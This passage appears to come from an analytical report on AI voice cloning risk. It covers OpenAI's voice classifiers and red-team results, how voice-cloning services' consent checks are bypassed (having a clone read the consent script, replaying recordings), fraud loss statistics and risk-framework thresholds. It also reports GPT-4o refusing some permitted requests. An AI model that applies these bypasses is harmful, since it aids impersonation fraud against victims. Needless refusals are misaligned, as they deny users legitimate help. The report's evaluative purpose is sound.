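The perfect recall has to be interpreted with more caution. If a classifier misses a share p of deviations, the chance that it misses none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Zero misses in 100 trials is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The limit falls to about 0.3% with 1,000 trials and 0.03% with 10,000. OpenAI gave no sample size, so the limit for its classifier is unknown.

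The calculation also assumes that real deviations resemble the ones in the test. OpenAI's test clips included other preset voices, clips in which the model copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. That mix is sensible for testing accidental deviations. But OpenAI claimed to catch all "meaningful" deviations without defining how far a voice has to drift to count as one.

OpenAI's conclusion about accidental copying still looks reasonable under pessimistic assumptions. If GPT-4o drifted into another voice once in 10,000 conversations, and the classifier missed 3% of those cases, users would hear a wrong voice in about three conversations per million. This estimate doesn't apply to a deliberate attacker, who can try hundreds of times, change the method after each failure and keep the one recording that gets through.

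### GPT-Live and the watermark

OpenAI published no new precision or recall figures for voice matching in GPT-Live. Its evidence comes from internal and external red teamers, who tested the model in several languages with the surrounding filters switched off. They first tested a version without safety training as a baseline, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. Because of the early findings, most of the effort focused on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm, whereas the model's responses on voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default".

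This is better evidence than the 2024 figures in one respect. Those figures measured how well a filter caught a model that sometimes strayed, whereas the GPT-Live testers examined the model without its filters. But OpenAI reported neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the rule of three can't be applied. It also didn't say whether the model refused to imitate people or was simply bad at it, and inability would give less assurance about the next version.

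OpenAI limits GPT-Live to predefined voices in ChatGPT. On 31 July 2026, it also added a watermark called SynthID to supported audio from ChatGPT Voice and from its API, which other companies use to build on its models. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes this as an extension of earlier work on images. The watermark is a signal in the sound itself, so it doesn't depend on a label attached to the file. Anyone can upload a recording to OpenAI's public checking tool, which looks for the signal, and organisations can build the check into their own software.

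A watermark can help an investigator trace a recording, but it does little for someone on the phone with a scammer. The person would have to record the call, upload the file and wait for a result while the caller demands money. A negative result also proves little. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that the company's detection tool may find nothing because the watermark has degraded or because the audio came from an older model. The tool also doesn't detect audio from other companies' models, which a scammer could use instead.

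### The cloning models that companies held back

Everyday harm can still keep a product off the market. In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a text-to-speech model that copies a speaker's voice from a single 15-second sample. The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the audio resembles how that speaker would read the text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company used the model for ChatGPT's voice feature from September 2023 and for six preset voices offered to developers from that November. Customers couldn't create new voices.

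On 29 March 2024, OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* announced that a small group of partners could use its voice-copying model, but that OpenAI would not release it widely because of the potential for misuse in an election year. Partners needed explicit consent from the original speaker, had to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used it. OpenAI chose to limit the release without being required to by a score under its Preparedness Framework.

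One of the pilots shows the kind of use that the restriction limited. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. The model could help her because it needed only a short recording made for another purpose, which would also make it useful to an impersonator.

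OpenAI said that any company broadly releasing synthetic voice technology should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice to the service, and should keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI was selling voice cloning to selected customers. The service works with GPT-Live and does much the same thing as Voice Engine, though OpenAI's guide for developers doesn't use that name. OpenAI asks for two recordings. In one, the speaker reads a set phrase confirming that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI using it. The other, up to 60 seconds long, is the sample to copy. OpenAI rejects the request if the speaker departs from the script or if the two voices don't match. An organisation can create at most 20 voices.

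This meets the first of OpenAI's 2024 conditions. The guide doesn't mention a no-go list, although OpenAI could have one without disclosing it. A patient who has already lost her speech, as in the school-project case, would struggle to pass the consent check because she would have to read the phrase aloud.

All API customers can also create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, without a recording or a consent step. OpenAI tells them not to request the voice of a named person or a child. Impersonating someone with a description is harder than with a recording, because words such as "raspy" and "mid-range pitch" fit thousands of people. Still, descriptions are another way for customers to give GPT-Live a voice that OpenAI didn't choose.

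Meta and Microsoft made similar decisions about their own models. In June 2023 Meta presented Voicebox, which could match a speaker's style from about two seconds of audio, but withheld the model and its code because of the risk of misuse. Later that year it let the public try a successor, Audiobox, in a demo that automatically watermarked the audio. To add a voice, users had to read aloud a prompt that changed at short intervals, which made it hard to use a prepared recording of somebody else.

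Microsoft presented VALL-E 2 in 2024 as a research project and had no plans to put it in a product or open it to the public. It does sell voice cloning through its Azure cloud service, where it requires a recording in which speakers state their own name and the name of the company that will use the synthetic voice. OpenAI also ended up selling voice cloning with a consent check.

### How well consent checks work

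GPT-4o's main safeguard is to compare audio with a handful of approved voices. A commercial cloning service can't do this, because its customers pay for voices that aren't on a preset list. It has to establish that the speaker agreed to be cloned, which is much harder.

In March 2025 Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of six popular services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. NBC Miami described the check at each service.

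| Service in 2025 | What the customer had to do | What would defeat the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | A false declaration |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice in real time | Playing an existing recording from a computer |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Having a clone from another service read the statement |

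NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard somewhat effective, while IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) relayed Consumer Reports' view that users could easily bypass it. Both descriptions can be true. Someone with only a YouTube clip can't pass the check directly, because the clip won't contain the consent statement. But they could clone the voice at a service that only asks users to tick a box, have the clone read the statement, and submit that recording to Descript.

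OpenAI's consent check has the same potential weakness. OpenAI publishes the consent phrases, so an impersonator could use a service without a consent check to make a cloned voice read them. OpenAI may have ways to detect synthetic speech, and limiting access to eligible customers removes most casual attackers. Still, even a good consent check is less effective when other services clone voices without one.

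Most of the companies also knew little about their customers. Claburn reported that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address to open an account. A banned customer may therefore return minutes later with a new email address.

Consumer Reports doesn't oppose voice cloning. *Statement of Justin Brookman* (Brookman, 2025), its testimony to the US Senate in May 2025, lists audio editing, film dubbing and narration among the legitimate uses. The organisation wants companies to add a technical check that the speaker has consented, and argues that products with minimal safeguards may already break consumer protection law.

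These weaknesses weren't new in 2025. Proof News tested cloning services in 2024 for *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent* and found the few technical hurdles fairly easy to get round. ElevenLabs objected that it required a live voice check, but only in its professional version, which was $99 a month. The reporters had used the $5 version. It was odd to leave the check out of the cheaper version, since scammers would most likely choose it. ElevenLabs has since described a live check as part of its cloning process.

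Speechify also seems to have added a step after the Consumer Reports review, with little effect. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed a complaint against the company with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general. Its *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared, relies on tests of the free and paid versions. Speechify now asked the customer to have the speaker read a particular script, but the testers found that the software didn't check the words, so a speaker could say anything and pass. They could also skip the reading by uploading an audio file. They then ticked the same kind of box as in 2025.

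The testers then gave Speechify scripts from known scams to read in those voices, including a call from a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail and a message from a boss who wanted gift cards. Speechify produced all of them. The testers also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and used it to repeat the message of the January 2024 robocall that told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary. Cloning was available on a plan advertised at $19 a month, although the complaint alleges that the company charges for a full year at once, which would be $228.

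The complaint is an advocacy group's case against a company, and its legal arguments may fail. The practical tests are easier to trust because anyone with a subscription can repeat them. Their results are more worrying than a missing consent check alone, because a service that can't verify consent could still block an obvious bail scam, and by this account Speechify didn't.

Companies have published much less about how often their safeguards work. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED about scams. In her letter to ElevenLabs, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published, she asked how many attempts to clone a no-go voice the company had detected, how many had succeeded, and what percentage it stopped in real time. That percentage is close to recall, which OpenAI reported for GPT-4o. Even an honest answer would be hard to interpret, because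 a company can't count copies it didn't detect.

OpenAI restricts voice copying to eligible customers, but its direct competitor xAI offers it as an ordinary feature. According to an October 2026 version of xAI's *Custom Voices*, customers can upload a clip of up to 120 seconds and start using the copied voice immediately. The instructions don't mention a consent recording, though xAI may run checks that they leave out. The service is available only in the United States and excludes Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data.

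### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards described so far all depend on a company running the model on its own computers. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't close a user's account or require a consent form. The developer can build in a watermark or a filter, but a skilled user may remove it.

People can also keep using a downloaded model after the company that made it closes. One tool in the Proof News test came from Coqui, which appeared to the reporters to be shutting down. Coqui had already released XTTS, a downloadable model that copies a voice from about six seconds of audio.

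Withholding a model doesn't keep its method secret either. In October 2024, sixteen months after Meta withheld Voicebox, a team of academic researchers in China released F5-TTS, an open-weight voice-cloning model. It uses the same basic approach as Voicebox, filling in missing speech from a text and the surrounding audio. The delay may have been worthwhile, but Meta could not extend it alone.

Open tools matter most for live calls, in which a scammer has to answer questions as they come. The Joint Economic Committee letters cite a September 2025 study by NCC Group, a cybersecurity company, on software that converts a caller's voice into someone else's during the conversation. The researchers concluded that people with limited money and technical skill can obtain what they need to do this.

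For this reason, a reliable classifier in ChatGPT is evidence of how safe ChatGPT is, but we learn very little from it about how easily a criminal can copy a voice. Product controls cover only the products that have them, so the case for classifying voice copying as an everyday harm has to rest on the limited damage each copy does. In 2024, OpenAI urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, a defence that works whichever model made the copy.

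## What the record of voice fraud shows

Nobody knows how much money criminals steal with cloned voices. The closest official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects the public's reports of online crime. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (April 2026) is the first edition to count AI-related complaints separately. It lists 22,364 of them for 2025, with losses of $893,346,472.

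AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of the roughly one million complaints the center received, and 4.3% of the $20.877 billion in total losses. The average loss was about $40,000 per AI-related complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints. People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, or about $112,000 per complaint.

### What counts as AI-related

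Under the FBI's definition, a complaint is AI-related if it mentions AI, even if nobody has shown that the criminal used it. The count could include an investor who lost money to a company with an imaginary AI trading program, but not a grandfather who sent bail money to a cloned voice and never suspected that it was cloned. AARP, the American organisation for older people, describes the $893 million as losses tied to AI-related scams. That is reasonable shorthand, but the figure is the total lost in complaints that mention AI.

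The FBI does not report what share of the losses came from voice fraud, but it breaks the losses down by type of crime and describes how criminals use AI in some of those crimes.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses in 2025 | Uses of AI that the FBI describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment scams | $632.0 million | Thousands of generated conversations; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
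| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | Emails that imitate an executive; cloned voices that request a payment |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives |
| Employment scams | $12.6 million | Faked voices, possibly deepfakes, in online job interviews |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into sending money by posing as someone it trusts, such as its chief executive or a supplier. The FBI also applies the term to schemes that use phone calls and virtual meetings.

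The FBI ties two kinds of scam mainly to voice. In employment scams, a job applicant fakes a voice, and in "distress" scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams in 2025, or about 0.6% of the $893 million in AI-related losses. Adding the losses from employment scams and all AI-related business email compromise brings the figure to about $48 million, or 5%. Voice-related losses could be higher, because an unknown part of the investment losses also involved fake voices. But most of the $893 million probably has little to do with voice cloning.

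The FBI's breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Each complaint has only one crime type, so the types should add up to the headline figures, but they total 13,496 complaints and about $799 million, which is 8,868 complaints and $95 million short. Any estimate of the voice share from these tables is therefore rough.

### From grandparents to finance departments

Family-emergency scams were effective before voice cloning existed. A caller claims to be a grandchild who has had an accident or needs bail, and asks the grandparent to keep it secret. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* covers a 2025 case with alleged losses of $21 million, more than four times the FBI's figure for distress scams in all of 2025. The article mentions voice cloning only in a general warning from the authorities, not as part of this case. Because a caller who cries convincingly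 on a bad phone line may not need a cloned voice, some of the money lost to voice-cloning scams would have been lost anyway, and only the rest is harm added by the technology.

Companies lose far more in a single deception. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. The employee had doubted an email supposedly from the company's chief financial officer, but a video meeting with deepfakes of the officer and other colleagues removed the doubt. The faces and the apparent agreement of several people mattered as well as the cloned voices.

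The largest alleged scheme became public in November 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), authorities in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested three men between June and September, and requests to extradite them are pending. Prosecutors in New York accuse the men of using "super intelligence" to defraud companies around the world. The prosecutors don't define the phrase or use the term "artificial intelligence". *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes the method as AI-generated voices and faces.

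Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) describes an alleged scheme in which, between 2024 and 2026, members of a group contacted an employee at a target company, posed as the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. They used AI to imitate the executive's voice or image on calls. The employee then had to contact a lawyer at a large international firm, also impersonated by the group, who gave the order to wire the money. One defendant allegedly played the British lawyers himself and kept a handwritten script called "Lawyer Call", with lines to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues. If this is accurate, the group used AI for impersonation, but a person still did much of the persuading.

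Prosecutors put total losses at more than $129 million but itemise only six victims, which lost $31.9 million between them. The largest itemised loss is $11,578,474, from a financial technology company in the United Kingdom. These are all allegations, and prosecutors haven't named the tools or distinguished voice from video.

Thomas Brewster reported in *Forbes* in 2021 that the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company had sent out $35 million in early 2020. The manager had recognised a company director's voice on the phone, and emails from a supposed lawyer confirmed the deal. Investigators in the United Arab Emirates believed that criminals had cloned the director's voice. The loss was larger than Arup's, which came four years later.

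### A scam operation without voices

Much AI-assisted fraud uses only text and pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead. The scammers used ChatGPT to invent people, to write and translate messages to their targets, and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some posed as romantic partners and claimed to know of a good investment, and others posed as police officers collecting fines.

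OpenAI's account doesn't mention voice. The conversations took place on WhatsApp and Telegram, and the scammers, who might not have spoken the victim's language, used ChatGPT to write for them. They could also have phoned their targets using another company's software, and OpenAI would have no way to see those calls. Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets, and some victims lost thousands of dollars each, though OpenAI could not verify those losses.

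This matters for the classification because voice is only one of several capabilities a model can give a scammer. A limit on voice cloning would not have affected this network, but a limit on how well a model may run long deceptive conversations, typed or spoken, might have.

### What listeners can hear

Experiments show how good the clones are more clearly than crime statistics do. Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, played people 80 voices, half of them human and half AI-generated, and asked which were which. Listeners judged 58% of the cloned voices and only 62% of the real ones to be human. Generated voices that didn't copy a particular person were easier to spot, and listeners judged 41% of those to be human.

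The gap between 58% and 62% is so small that a listener's judgement is almost worthless as evidence. If half the voices a listener hears are clones, any one of them has a 50% chance of being real. Once the listener decides that a voice sounds human, that chance rises only to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.58), or just under 52%.

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found that when participants compared a clone with a recording of the real speaker, they took the two for the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, when participants were asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they caught about 60% of the clones, and guessing would have caught half. The first result is more worrying for fraud, since a scammer needs the victim to recognise the voice.

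Listeners did better in an older experiment, reported in *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes* (2023). Mai and colleagues tested 529 people in English and Mandarin, and the participants detected 73% of the fakes. The generated speech was cruder, and the tasks differ too much to treat the drop from 73% to 60% as a trend.

Listeners in these experiments know that some of the voices are fake, but a parent who answers the phone at night has no such warning, and the phone line removes some of the detail that might reveal a clone. The parent can, however, ask a question that only the real child could answer, or hang up and call back, which the listeners couldn't do. The experiments support the claim that people can't rely on their ears to detect cloned voices, but they don't show that cloned-voice scams usually succeed.

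### How far the figures could be off

People who can't tell that a voice is cloned can't report that it was. The FBI also argues that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved, because AI-related investment losses were $632 million while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. Some victims surely don't realise, but the difference is poor evidence of this, since it would be the same if most investment scammers had not used AI.

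The executive-impersonation case is a better indication of an undercount. One group allegedly took $129 million, an average of $43 million a year over the calendar years 2024 to 2026. That is more than the FBI's 2025 total for all AI-related business email compromise, which was $30.3 million from 135 complaints. Some of the group's victims were outside the United States, so the comparison isn't exact, but it's hard to believe that the 135 complaints cover most of the problem.

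Many victims also never report the crime. Individuals may be embarrassed, and companies may worry about their reputation. Hong Kong police described the Arup theft in February 2024 without naming the company, which did not confirm that it was the victim until May. In the 2024 edition of *Protecting Older Consumers*, the Federal Trade Commission estimated that US losses to fraud of every kind could have been as high as $158.3 billion in 2023 after allowing for unreported cases, compared with about $10 billion reported. The higher figure depends on strong assumptions about how rarely victims report fraud.

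Fraud reports can also overstate the use of AI. An employee who has wired millions to a scammer has a good reason to say that the voice was a perfect copy, and in most cases nobody has a recording to check. The FBI's analysts review complaints where appropriate, but the AI label is still based initially on the victim's account.

Applying the FBI's 4.3% share to the Federal Trade Commission's upper estimate gives roughly $6.8 billion a year in AI-related fraud, nearly eight times the reported figure. Even that may be too low if victims often don't notice the AI, though fraud involving cloned voices would be a smaller, unknown part of the total. The uncertainty is very large, but the classification depends on whether losses could be high enough to count as catastrophic.

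### The five criteria, applied to cloned-voice fraud

OpenAI measures a capability at every covered release only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Cloned-voice fraud fits some of these criteria well and others poorly.

Criminals have already used copied voices to steal payments, but OpenAI's criterion requires a causal path to *severe* harm, and cloned-voice fraud probably doesn't meet that requirement. "Hundreds of billions of dollars" must mean at least $200 billion. At the average loss in an AI-related complaint, criminals would have to defraud about five million people to take that much, and they would have to move the money while banks watched the losses grow. A forged recording of a central banker might do more damage by starting a market panic, but a denial could follow within minutes, and nobody has shown how the damage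 would last.

The risk is at least partly measurable. The listener studies measured how often people accept a clone as the real speaker, and a developer could repeat such a test with each new model. It is harder to estimate expected losses from the results. A model that fooled 80% of listeners instead of 60% wouldn't necessarily help criminals steal a third more, since a scam also needs a target's phone number, a believable story and somewhere to send the money. OpenAI accepts similar gaps in biology, where answering laboratory questions well is only indirect evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. Excluding voice fraud because of this gap would therefore be inconsistent.

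The case for the upper tier fails most clearly on severity. The table compares several losses with the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold and with the $1 billion threshold in California's law on frontier models. California's threshold applies to a single incident, so the table includes annual totals only for scale.

| Loss | Amount | Share of $200 billion | Share of $1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
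| Distress scams, 2025 | Just over $5 million | 0.003% | 0.5% |
| Largest itemised victim in the November 2026 charges | $11.6 million | 0.006% | 1.2% |
| Arup, 2024 | $25.6 million | 0.013% | 2.6% |
| Japanese company's Hong Kong branch, 2020 | $35 million | 0.018% | 3.5% |
| Whole scheme in the November 2026 charges | $129 million | 0.06% | 13% |
| All AI-related complaints, 2025 | $893 million | 0.4% | 89% |
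| All online fraud reported to the FBI, 2025 | $17.7 billion | 8.8% | 1,770% |

Reaching OpenAI's $200 billion threshold would take about 1,550 schemes the size of the alleged $129 million one, or 5,700 losses like the one in 2020. Even if every online fraud that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 had depended on a cloned voice, the total would have been less than a tenth of that amount. Accounting for underreporting doesn't close the gap. The rough $6.8 billion estimate for AI-related fraud is about 3% of $200 billion, and the Federal Trade Commission's upper estimate for *all* American fraud also falls short. Worldwide losses are larger, but cloned voices would have to account for an enormous part of them. The other half of OpenAI's threshold, thousands of deaths or grave injuries, hardly applies to a stolen payment.

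Large thefts using cloned voices are not net new, since the $35 million case came before OpenAI's suggested baseline of 2021, but the cost and the kind of attacker have changed. In 2020 a criminal probably needed some expertise to clone a director's voice well enough for a phone call, whereas by 2025 a customer with a few dollars and a short clip could use a commercial service. OpenAI's wording allows for this kind of change, so cloned-voice fraud arguably meets the criterion, although the new outcome would be cheap fraud by amateurs rather than larger fraud.

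Voice fraud partly meets the last criterion. A single theft is fast and often permanent. Prosecutors in the $129 million case allege that the group converted the money into cryptocurrency, which makes recovery difficult. But the FBI can sometimes freeze a transfer if the victim reports it quickly. Society as a whole also has plenty of time to respond. Banks can delay unusual payments, and companies can require a second person to confirm a transfer by calling a known number.

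Cloned-voice fraud falls far short of the severity criterion, and the wider harm to society also fails the speed criterion. The fraud meets or nearly meets the criteria for measurability and novelty. OpenAI's placement of voice copying in the lower tier follows from its own criteria. This would hold even if the FBI's figures were a hundred times too low, because the annual total would still be below $200 billion.

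### Adding up small losses

One objection is that this result depends on how one counts harm, since OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't require a single event. If a technology causes $200 billion of damage through five million separate incidents, the victims are no better off than if one event had caused it all. A company that counts only spectacular events will tend to overlook harms that fall on many people separately, many of them old or poor.

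This is a fair objection to counting each victim alone, but a running total with no time limit has a different problem, because any steady loss eventually reaches the threshold. At the 2025 rate, losses from AI-related complaints would take about 224 years to reach $200 billion, and losses from all reported online fraud would take a little over 11. Email and telephones would both count as catastrophic technologies by that method. A total needs a time period, and a year is a natural choice because regulators and police already publish annual figures.

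A year of AI-related fraud losses is currently far below OpenAI's bar. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 26% from 2024 to 2025. If AI-related losses rose at that rate, they would pass $200 billion a year in about 2049, or in 2033 if they doubled every year. Their actual growth rate is unknown because 2025 is the first year with a count, and a rise in the next edition could partly reflect victims who have learned to mention AI.

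The period over which losses are counted matters much more under California's $1 billion threshold. The alleged $129 million scheme would reach about an eighth of the threshold if it counted as a single incident, and the largest itemised loss to one victim would reach about a hundredth. But losses from AI-related complaints totalled about $893 million in 2025. If the law counted annual totals, a rise of about 12% in 2026 would take AI-related fraud over the threshold, although voice fraud alone would still be far below it. The law's condition about human oversight would still exclude most of this fraud.

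Adding up losses also makes it harder to tell how much harm a particular model caused. Suppose criminals use a new voice model in scams that take $100 million. Some of the victims would have fallen for a human actor, as the grandparents in the $21 million case may have done. Others would have been fooled by a clone made with another company's software. The model caused only the losses that would not have happened without it, and nobody has measured those. A developer needs this smaller figure to decide whether to release a model, but the full $100 million is the relevant figure when a government decides how much to spend on fraud prevention.

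Known voice fraud also doesn't meet OpenAI's criteria of severity and speed at the same time, however the thefts are counted. Individual thefts are quick but small, and the larger total builds up over a year, which gives people time to respond. To be both severe and fast, voice fraud would have to reach millions of people within days. That would require vast numbers of automated callers and a banking system that kept paying out, and none of the known cases looks like that.

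### Meta's opposite answer

Meta put fraud in its upper tier two months before OpenAI rewrote its framework. In version 1.1 of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) grouped its catastrophic outcomes under cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The cyber outcomes included an automated break-in at a well-protected company and the automated discovery of serious flaws in popular software. They also included widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations through long-form fraud and scams at scale. "Long-form" refers to scams that build over an extended exchange, as the Cambodian network's fake romances did. Fraud was therefore one outcome within Meta's cyber category, and voice was only one possible means of committing it.

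The disagreement is surprising because OpenAI based its criteria partly on Meta's and mainly added the requirement that a risk be measurable. The important difference is how severe the harm must be. Meta requires a "catastrophic" outcome, which it defines as large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, but it sets no numerical threshold. A wave of scams that cost $10 billion and emptied the savings of a hundred thousand families could meet that definition, though the loss would be a twentieth of OpenAI's minimum.

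Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities a model would need to cause them, because it expects the outcomes to stay the same while the technology changes. Scaled fraud fits this approach well because people have lost money to fraud for centuries. The main limit on fraud is labour. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced workers. Those scams cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, across 61,559 complaints. If software could run the conversations, the number of workers would no longer limit the number of victims.

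At the same average loss of about $117,000, automated fraud would have to reach 1.7 million American victims in a year to cause $200 billion in losses. That is 28 times as many victims as in 2025, but under 1% of the country's adults. It would be an extraordinary failure of banks and police, but it is more plausible than 1,550 copies of the executive-impersonation scheme. Meta's position is therefore stronger for automated fraud in general than for voice cloning. But Meta, like OpenAI, requires the harm to be instantaneous or irremediable, and losses on this scale would probably build up over months, giving banks and governments time to act. Meta withheld the detailed steps of its scenarios, partly for security reasons, so outsiders can't check how it dealt with this.

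The classification affected what Meta committed to do with a model. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards one of the framework's scenarios until it had reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not fix the problem, Meta would stop developing it. A voice-cloning model would rarely meet the second test, because criminals can already download tools that do the same job. A model that could run thousands of scams from first message to final payment might meet it.

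Meta has since replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 8 April as a more rigorous version. The new framework keeps the two original areas and adds loss of control. It also lowers the test for the most serious level, from whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario to whether it would substantially contribute to one. The existence of similar tools elsewhere is therefore a weaker reason not to assign that level. The framework's introduction lists only the three broad areas, so it is unclear from the introduction whether cybersecurity still includes scaled fraud.

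The new version also includes a group of possible catastrophes that Meta wants to investigate before it can measure them rigorously. Fraud would belong in this group if Meta no longer considers it a full catastrophic outcome. The reporting rules mention speech explicitly. Meta may have to publish a new assessment if it adds speech to a released model and the change materially increases the model's abilities in one of the three areas. Whether a more convincing telephone voice would trigger that rule depends on whether Meta still counts large-scale fraud as a cyber risk.

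## Testing spoken conversation for everyday harm

In an ordinary conversation with a voice assistant, the person most at risk is usually the user, whereas the victim of a voice-cloning crime is the person on the other end of the call. The model might guess the user's religion, read out instructions for a crime, respond badly to someone who is considering suicide, or take the place of the user's friends. It might also identify a stranger from a recording. OpenAI treats all of these as everyday harms and tests for them by checking how the model behaves, but it changed its testing method considerably between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-Live in 2026.

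### Turning text tests into speech

In 2024, OpenAI's existing safety tests for chatbots consisted of typed questions. To reuse them on GPT-4o, OpenAI converted each question to audio with Voice Engine, its text-to-speech model. GPT-4o answered in speech, and OpenAI scored a transcript of the answer with the same classifier it used for text. OpenAI examined the sound of an answer only where the sound mattered, as in the check for copied voices.

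With this method, OpenAI could ask GPT-4o the same question in text and in audio. When requests were for content that OpenAI doesn't allow, the model avoided an unsafe answer 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. When requests were harmless, it avoided refusing 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio. The second measure is useful because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. OpenAI concluded that safety training on text carried over well to speech. That seems fair. Unsafe answers did rise from 5% in text to 7% in audio, but OpenAI didn't report how many questions it used, so the rise could be chance.

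Speaker identification needed a separate test because the right answer depends on whether the words or only the voice identify the speaker. GPT-4o is allowed to name Abraham Lincoln when someone in a recording says "four score and seven years ago", since the words identify him. It should refuse to name a celebrity reading a random sentence, because it could recognise the person only by voice. Training raised correct refusals from 0.83 in an early version to 0.98 in the released one. Correct answers to the permitted questions rose from 0.70 to 0.83, so the released model still refused about one harmless request in six.

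Both kinds of error became rarer, and the released model erred far more often by refusing a permitted question than by naming someone it shouldn't. That balance is reasonable, because a wrongful identification could expose a private individual. A 2% failure rate matters little if a user tries once, but more if someone submits thousands of recordings. The score doesn't measure whether the names GPT-4o gave were correct.

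The results for guessing a speaker's traits were weaker. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse questions that can't be answered from audio, such as how intelligent a speaker is, and to answer cautiously when audio might be enough, such as when asked about a speaker's accent. The share of correct responses rose from 0.60 to 0.84. This score covers both kinds of question, so the remaining 16% could be guesses about people's religion, which could expose them to discrimination, or needless refusals to mention a British accent, which are a nuisance.

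OpenAI acknowledged several limits to the method. Some errors could come from Voice Engine misreading a question. Equations and computer code are awkward to read aloud, so OpenAI mostly left them out. A synthetic voice also doesn't reproduce the range of tones people use, the noise around them, or other people talking over them. The transcript leaves out the tone of the model's answers, so a mocking answer and a kind one can read the same.

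Accent was the only kind of variation OpenAI measured. It had Voice Engine imitate 27 English speakers from a wide range of countries and compared GPT-4o's performance with these voices to its performance with three standard voices. GPT-4o did slightly but not significantly worse on knowledge and common-sense questions with the varied voices, and its safety behaviour didn't differ. OpenAI had only anecdotal evidence about noise, but poor audio, echoes, background sounds and interruptions all seemed to weaken the safeguards. The 93% score therefore applies to conditions close to clear speech in a quiet room.

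### Real recordings and deliberately hard cases

For GPT-Live, OpenAI built two new sets of tests. One uses recordings from people who agreed to share their voice conversations to help improve the models. OpenAI removes ineligible recordings, takes steps to strip out personal information, and transcribes the recordings. It then generates GPT-Live's replies and judges whether they are safe. OpenAI doesn't specify whether GPT-Live receives the original sound or only the transcript. If it receives only the transcript, the test misses tone and noise, as the 2024 method did.

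The other set is synthetic. OpenAI generates written prompts from its safety policies, targeting rare situations and the boundaries of what it allows, and converts them into speech. This resembles the 2024 method, except that OpenAI designed these prompts for voice.

The table compares GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, with the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. Higher scores are better.

| Category | Real prompts, older mode | Real prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, older mode | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
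| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The clearest improvement is in illicit behaviour, where failures on real prompts fell from 26% to 3%. Results for self-harm also improved on both sets. OpenAI adapted its crisis helpline support to voice for conversations about self-harm, and it may notify parents with linked accounts if their teenager shows signs of suicidal intent.

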